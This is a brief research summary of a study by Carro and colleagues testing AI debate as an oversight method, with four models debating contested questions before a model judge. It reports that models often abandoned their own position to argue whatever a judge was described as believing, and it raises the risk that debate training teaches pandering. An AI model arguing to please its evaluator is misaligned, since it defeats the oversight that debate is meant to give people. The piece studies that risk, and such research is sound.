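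Researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 dilemmas and contentious questions. They put each question to each model five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended positions they held. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the models' views, it rated the arguments models made against their own positions as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people.

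When models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own position if the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. Without that description, they rarely did. A model trained to win debates might therefore learn to argue for whatever the judge already believes. The second speaker also had a significant advantage when the models took turns.

Carro and colleagues regard the persuasiveness result as support for debate's central assumption. But the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time across repeated debates, even though different models defended it. If the judge and the debaters had learned similar moral views in training, the debaters may have done better when arguing for their own positions because the judge already agreed with them.
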